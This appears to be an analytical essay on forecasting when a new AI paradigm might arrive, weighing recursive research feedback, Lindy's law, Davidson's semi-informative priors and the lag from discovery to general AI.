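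The missing idea may also be a recombination of existing parts, as AlexNet and most of the transformer were. The abstraction barrier wouldn't prevent such a discovery, since even people who argue that the barrier exists agree that models are good at recombining human concepts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. The persona paper also received its highest grade, 3 out of 4, for originality. Current agents may therefore have less trouble thinking of plausible combinations than picking one and sticking with it.

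Trying many combinations could make up for some of that poor judgment. If each candidate independently had one chance in a thousand of being right, accurately testing 1,000 of them would give a 63% chance of finding at least one that was right (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But copies of one model are likely to propose similar candidates and make similar mistakes, so the tests would be far from independent. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models gains from working together.

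### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Better agents could speed up the research that produces still better agents. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from slight assistance to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model it would if

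r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research effort, e is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and convert its points so that c is about 6.5. They set r at 1. The condition then holds if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5). Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, below the required 1, so the feedback can't yet sustain itself.

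Feedback below the threshold can still matter a lot. Write k for the product and g₀ for the growth in research effort that comes from people and chips. In steady growth, algorithmic efficiency then grows at the rate

g = r·g₀ / (1 − k).

With k at 0.585 (0.09 × 6.5), this is 2.4 times the rate without feedback, if the other quantities stay constant.

The conclusion depends heavily on r, and estimates from the available data range from about 0.4 to 2.1. At the low end, the threshold rises to 38% a point, far above what current agents achieve. At the high end, it falls to about 7%, which the reported 9% already exceeds. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it seems better to read it as showing that the threshold is within the range of current uncertainty than that AI research is below it.

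The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors write in a research note published by METR (2026) that shortages of data, chips or experiments could each cut an acceleration short. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

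It may be hard to tell from the pace of progress when AI research crosses the threshold at which improvements amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research, much as epidemiologists model whether each infection leads to more than one other. In that model, research can cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without crossing it. Astra's jump in scores is therefore weak evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining.

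A self-sustaining loop also might not produce the missing idea. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so agents could keep making training cheaper while the resulting models remained unable to learn a job over several months. Cheaper training would help anyone who already had a candidate method for lasting learning, but somebody would still have to recognize that the method was worth the computation.

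## How likely is a new discovery by a given year, and how soon would it matter?

Nobody knows what the missing idea is, so any estimate of when it will arrive has to rest on other evidence, such as how much time has already passed without it. Scott Alexander made an estimate of this kind in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. To judge how much general AI would have in common with language models, he pictures the history of the field as an evolutionary tree, in which Claude shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot and a much more distant one with everything else that descends from the multilayer perceptron. He argues that general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. He therefore considers a missing idea as large as the transformer, from 2017, and one as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

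### Lindy's law

He estimates the length of the wait with Lindy's law, which gives even odds that something will last as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the law with two geysers. A geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because you would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. One that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the hour.

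The formula needs only the assumption that we are looking at a random moment in the wait. The fraction f of the wait that is already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a years have passed, the whole wait is a/f years, and it ends within the next t years if f is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

The ten-minute geyser has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the hour, while the other has a chance of about one in 880 million.

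The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large discovery is 3/(9+3), or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For a discovery as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 16 years ago, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years and 50% in 16. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough tend to put general AI about three to five years away. By his numbers, someone who believes a new paradigm is necessary should still see a one-in-four chance of it arriving in that time.

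The same formula also allows very long waits, with a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. These long waits make the average infinite, so the formula is useful only for estimating the median.

The answer also depends on which landmark discoveries one picks and how one dates them. Counting from attention in 2014 gives a median wait of 12 years. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a large discovery, the median wait falls to two years. Dating deep learning from the 1986 backpropagation paper lowers the five-year chance of an equally large discovery from 24% to 11%.

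Six landmarks are too few to test the law properly. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multilayer perceptron, the law would have given a 50% chance of another landmark by 1985. The next one came in 2010, and the law gave a wait that long a 21% chance. In 2016, the law would have given a 14% chance of another landmark within a year, and one arrived in that time. Neither result is strong evidence against the law, but a law that allows for such different waits is hard to refute and a weak guide to when the next landmark will come.

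Davidson thinks Lindy's law usually makes waits look too short. His example is a month-old building, which nobody would expect to stand for only one more month, because most buildings last much longer. Similarly, one month after the transformer paper, the law gave even odds of another discovery that size within a month. The law becomes a good approximation only when something has lasted much longer than anyone expected, which is hardly true of the nine years without another discovery as large as the transformer.

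Alexander, by contrast, thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait. He calls it "a useful upper bound" because the number of researchers has been growing fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people look for an idea should offer more chances of finding it than a year with one thousand. Suppose that research effort has grown by 25% a year since 2017 and that every unit of effort is equally likely to produce the discovery. If effort in 2017 was 1 unit a year, it is now 1.25⁹, or about 7.5 units a year, and the total since 2017 is

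(1.25⁹ − 1) / ln 1.25 ≈ 28.9 units.

Lindy's law gives a 50% chance that the discovery will take at most another 28.9 units of research effort. The field would complete those units in 3.9 years at the present rate, or in 2.8 years if effort keeps growing by 25% a year. The median estimate based on calendar time alone was nine years.

The 25% growth rate is an illustration, close to the growth in NeurIPS submissions over the past decade (28% a year) but far above Davidson's figure of 11% for researchers. Growth of 11% gives a median of 5.8 years if effort stays flat from now on and 4.6 years if it keeps growing. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. With λ at 0.4, 25% growth in effort counts as only about 9%, and the medians become 6.2 and 4.9 years.

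Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If computation is the effort that matters, there are even odds of a discovery within six months. But the same calculation would have given six months in 2020 and in every year since. When effort grows this fast, almost all of it is recent, so earlier failures hardly affect the estimate.

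Davidson rejects the assumption that each researcher-year has an equal chance of success, because under it a thousand years of exponentially growing effort could fail and the forecaster would be just as confident about the following year. He starts instead from the fact that we don't know even roughly how much effort the goal needs. It might take ten thousand researcher-years or ten million. Doubling total effort from ten thousand to twenty thousand should then be about as likely to reach the goal as doubling it from ten million to twenty million.

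He therefore counts each 1% rise in total effort since the field began as one trial, meaning one chance to succeed. He dates the field from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave it its name. If effort has always grown by 25% a year, the total also grows by 25% a year, and every year contains about 22 trials. At that rate, there have been about 200 trials since 2017 and another 200 will take another nine years, so counting trials gives the same answer as counting calendar years.

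| What counts as an equal chance | Median wait if effort keeps growing 25% a year | Median wait if effort stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 9 years | 9 years |
| A unit of research effort | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| A 1% rise in total effort since 1956 | 9 years | 29 years |

The right-hand column shows how much is at stake. If effort stops growing, a 1% rise in the total takes longer and longer to achieve, and the median wait is 29 years. Someone who counts units of effort sees the same flat budget and expects the discovery in about four. (The table assumes growth of 25% ever since 1956, which is unrealistic. If growth was 11% until 2017 and 25% afterward, the bottom row becomes 6.7 and 15.6 years.)

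Davidson's way of counting also follows from the idea production function, if we set λ at 1. Integrating dA/dt = θ·S·A^φ over time gives

A = [(1 − φ)·θ·R]^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is all the research effort so far and φ is below 1. Every 1% rise in R then raises the stock of ideas by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. If we also assume that every 1% rise in A has the same chance of reaching the goal, his definition follows. He admits that this last assumption is not trivial. A missing idea could, for example, become much easier to find once some particular tool exists.

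So the growth in AI research can cut the expected wait by more than two-thirds or leave it unchanged, and no available data settle which is right. I don't think the choice is arbitrary, though. People who cite this growth as a reason for optimism often forget how much research has already failed to produce a successor to the transformer. With steady growth of 25% a year, about 87% of all AI research took place after 2017. If all that work hasn't produced a successor, one is probably harder to find than it seemed in 2017.

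Most of this work arguably wasn't looking for a successor. If we therefore don't count it as failed attempts, we also shouldn't count similar future work as chances to find one. If the leading laboratories avoid new paradigms until scaling stalls, as Alexander believes, their growth before then shouldn't bring a discovery sooner.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson developed his method in 2021 to forecast general AI itself, so his results don't estimate the chance of a single discovery. His definition is also stricter than "most cognitive work", because it requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

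He starts with Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(n + 2), as if there had already been one success and one failure before the count began. With 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the chance of general AI is 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036. As the trials get shorter, Laplace's rule turns into Lindy's law, and it has the same defect. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50% chance of building general AI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

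Davidson replaces the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard the goal looked before anyone tried.
- The number of virtual successes sets how quickly failure changes one's mind. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110.
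- The start date decides which failures count.
- The trial definition decides whether the forecaster counts years, research effort or computation.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the next t trials after n failures works out as

t / (N + n − 1 + t).

He chooses N by looking at comparable cases. Among 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, the median time to completion was 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have about one chance in 170 of falling in any given year. He considers all such comparisons fairly weak, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with 1/300 as his central value. For general AI by the end of 2036, counting calendar years, this gives

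16 / (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4%.

To account for the number of researchers, he compares AI's growth with that of an ordinary field. American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year, while AI grew by about 11%, so the total number of researcher-years in AI rises by 1% about 2.5 times as often as in an ordinary field. The 64 past years therefore count as about 159 trials and the 16 future years as about 40, which makes the chance 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increased the number of future trials by nearly 150% but only doubled the probability, because it also increased the number of past failures by the same percentage.

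His central estimate is 15% when he counts each 1% rise in the computation used for the largest system so far as one trial. The increase comes partly from rapid growth in computation and partly from giving half the weight to start dates much later than 1956, on the theory that nobody could have built general AI before computers approached the power of a brain. Combining the three ways of counting, and allowing a 10% initial chance that general AI is impossible, he gets 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his combined forecast as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

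These percentages are now badly out of date. The largest training run Davidson knew of was GPT-3's, which cost about $4.6 million. He cautiously assumed that the largest run would cost $100 million by 2036, but even the low estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $130 million. Many of the trials he expected over 16 years have therefore already happened. Their early arrival would raise his percentages, but their failure lowers them. He calculated in advance that his 8% would drop to 4.6% if there was still no general AI by 2025.

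More importantly, he deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told only the yearly figures on inputs and that general AI didn't exist yet. That was a reasonable exercise in 2021. Counting calendar years from the end of 2026 with the same inputs gives a probability of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, by 2036. I doubt that anyone who has watched Astra learn an unfamiliar game would accept that number without adjusting it a lot.

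The method has held up better because it makes the forecaster state assumptions that Lindy's law leaves unstated. To apply it to the missing idea, suppose that in 2017 a well-informed person would have given one chance in 15 that another discovery as large as the transformer would arrive within a year. This figure is invented, but it doesn't seem unreasonable for ideas that change a whole field. After nine years without one, the chance within the next three years is 3/(15 + 9 − 1 + 3), or 12%, and the median wait is 23 years. Alexander's method gives 25% and nine years. The whole difference comes from taking into account that such discoveries were never likely to arrive within a few months of each other.

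The weakness is that somebody has to choose the 15. Moving Davidson's first-trial probability from one end of his range to the other changes his calendar-year figure from 1.5% to 8.9%. He calls this input the most important one and says that his way of choosing it is highly subjective. Lindy's law has the same problem, because using it amounts to choosing a first-trial probability so high that the choice soon stops mattering. Few people would defend that choice if they had to state it.

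### When more than one thing is missing

Davidson also models the case in which general AI requires several separate achievements. Each achievement has its own first-trial probability and record of failures, and the chance that all are complete by a given year is the product of their separate chances.

Requiring more than one achievement slightly raises his figure for 2036. If he keeps the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, the calendar-year figure rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A project with many parts almost never succeeds in its first decades, so the same total probability has to fall in later ones. The model also assumes only that at least one part is unfinished, so under the model a single step might remain.

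The forecast depends heavily on how many achievements are still missing. Davidson illustrates this using Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, which is too generous. After 64 years of work, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. By 2120 the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%, so additional missing achievements reduce the probability by a much larger factor for 2036 than for 2120.

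Alexander's calculation changes in the same way if general AI needs two discoveries as large as the transformer. If researchers have been looking for both since 2017, the chance of having both within nine years is 25% instead of 50%, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 22. With three discoveries, the median wait is about 35 years. These waits would be longer if researchers couldn't start on one discovery before making the previous one.

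All of this assumes that the discoveries are independent, which Davidson points out is an extreme assumption. If 997 of a project's thousand parts were finished, the model would still rate the last three as very hard, because its estimate for each part ignores success on the others. The gaps that critics see in language models overlap a good deal, and one method of lasting learning might close several of them. In that case, the single-discovery calculation is closer to the truth.

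### Forecasting past a change of paradigm

In a report mainly about what happens after general AI, Genewein and colleagues write that predicting true paradigm shifts and their impacts is "near impossible". They don't dismiss such shifts, but they mostly discuss changes that researchers are already working on.

They also draw an unusual boundary between a "paradigm shift" and "evolutions" of the present paradigm. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach, which produces models with frozen parameters, is insufficient for general AI. Yet they class continual learning, much longer contexts and working memory as evolutions, because large groups of researchers are already pursuing them with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimizing networks, perhaps on different hardware. They think some of the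 evolutions are necessary for general AI, but don't say the same of the shifts. A reader who accepts their classification could agree with most of what Byrnes or Hassabis says is missing and still have no reason to estimate when a discovery will come by counting from the transformer.

Their objection is stronger against forecasts of what a new paradigm will do than against forecasts of when it will arrive. Insurers can estimate how often large earthquakes occur without knowing where the next one will be. But Alexander also thinks extrapolating from present scaling may work even if language models fail, since a new paradigm would most likely begin where they stop and continue at the same rate. There is little reason to expect the same rate. The transformer mattered so much because it changed how quickly performance improves with computation, and a successor could raise or lower that rate again.

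Genewein and colleagues agree with him on one point. They expect paradigm shifts to come in response to hitting the ceiling of the current approach. If so, the chance of a discovery changes from year to year, whereas Lindy's law and Davidson's trials both assume it is constant. The chance would be low while scaling works and rise sharply when scaling stops working.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this pattern with the airspeed record, which is also a warning. The record rose through three or four generations of engines, with a better type taking over whenever the old one reached its limits. Then the ramjet reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody wanted to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. AI companies are clearly willing to pay now, but a long stall in scaling might reduce their revenue and investors' patience just when they needed both.

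A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argues that companies in a race must already be working hard on every available approach, and asks what else Sutskever's company could be doing. But the commenter agrees with Alexander that the search for a new paradigm won't get researchers' full effort until scaling stalls.

### From the idea to a working system

A discovery takes time to produce general AI. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks most of those five years went into scaling up, which the field wouldn't have to repeat. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

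The arithmetic supports him on computation. Davidson puts GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations. An H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, so it could in principle do that work in about seven minutes. In practice no one could spread the job over so many chips, but a tenth of the fleet would need little more than an hour. Machines like that did not exist until years after the original transformer was introduced.

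Whether such a fleet is enough for general AI depends on how the new method learns. Davidson cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand H100s could perform in about a month for perhaps $1.4 million in rent. A method that had to repeat the work of evolution would need an estimated 10⁴¹ operations, which no one could afford. Davidson doesn't take either comparison literally and uses them only to mark out a range. A method that learned as efficiently as a child could evidently be trained on existing chips.

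ChatGPT is a doubtful endpoint for measuring the delay, however. It was the first commercially successful product built on the transformer, but hardly anyone now calls the 2022 version general AI. If transformers do lead to general AI, it will have taken at least nine years from their invention. During that time developers also had to learn how to train models on human feedback, make them reason at length and let them use tools. A new paradigm might be able to reuse some of that work, but probably not all of it.

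Byrnes argues in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom" that the delay would be very short. He expects the next paradigm to resemble the way the brain learns and to have a fairly simple core. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, it will take between zero and thirty person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, which is well beyond general AI.

He reasons that language models became useful early because they imitate people who already know things, so the public could watch them improve from amusing to helpful to expert. A system that has to work everything out for itself lacks this head start. It looks like a toy until its learning algorithm is nearly right, and by then the same algorithm can learn almost anything. He takes the human brain as evidence that this is possible, since people use it for science and engineering that evolution never prepared them for.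 In his scenario, the discovery might attract little attention until very late, and outsiders would see almost none of the remaining work.

This account is coherent, but each part of it could take longer than he thinks. Graphics processors suit transformers, but they may not suit a system that changes its weights after every experience, because those changes must happen in order and extra chips don't help much with sequential steps. Serving customers would be awkward too. Many users can now share one set of weights, but a commenter at Astral Codex Ten points out that if models kept learning after deployment, each company would need its own copy and would have to start over whenever the developer released a better model.

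Data could be a worse obstacle. A system that learns from consequences needs an environment to act in. Computers can run games thousands of times faster than real life, but laboratory experiments and business negotiations can't be sped up that way, and simulations of them are often poor. Even if thirty years of computation can be done in a month, gathering thirty years of real experience would still take thirty years unless many copies of the system can gather it at once and pool what they learn.

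The first version of a new method is also likely to work poorly. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI worker that keeps learning but does so a hundred times more slowly than a person. Someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and correct a mistake 200 times before it changed. It would be a scientific breakthrough, but it would learn too slowly to be useful as an employee. Making it practical is engineering, which today's AI agents are already good at, so this part of the delay may be shorter than it was for the transformer. Byrnes's figure of thirty person-years would be very little for any large piece of software, and especially for this one.

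The delay between the discovery and general AI matters most for short forecasts. Lindy's law, applied to the nine-year-old transformer, gives a 50% chance of the discovery within nine years. If turning it into general AI takes one more year, the chance of general AI within those nine years is 8/17, or 47%. If it takes five more years, the chance is 4/13, or 31%. For a forecast only five years ahead, a one-year delay lowers the chance from 36% to 31%, and a five-year delay lowers it to zero.

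Part of the delay may already be over, because it takes time to recognize a large discovery. In 2018 few people would have put the transformer on a list next to deep learning. Suppose recognition takes about four years. Then we can be sure only that nothing as large appeared between 2017 and 2022. Applying Lindy's law to those five years gives a 4/9 (44%) chance that someone has published the next one since, though that estimate is no more reliable than the law's others.
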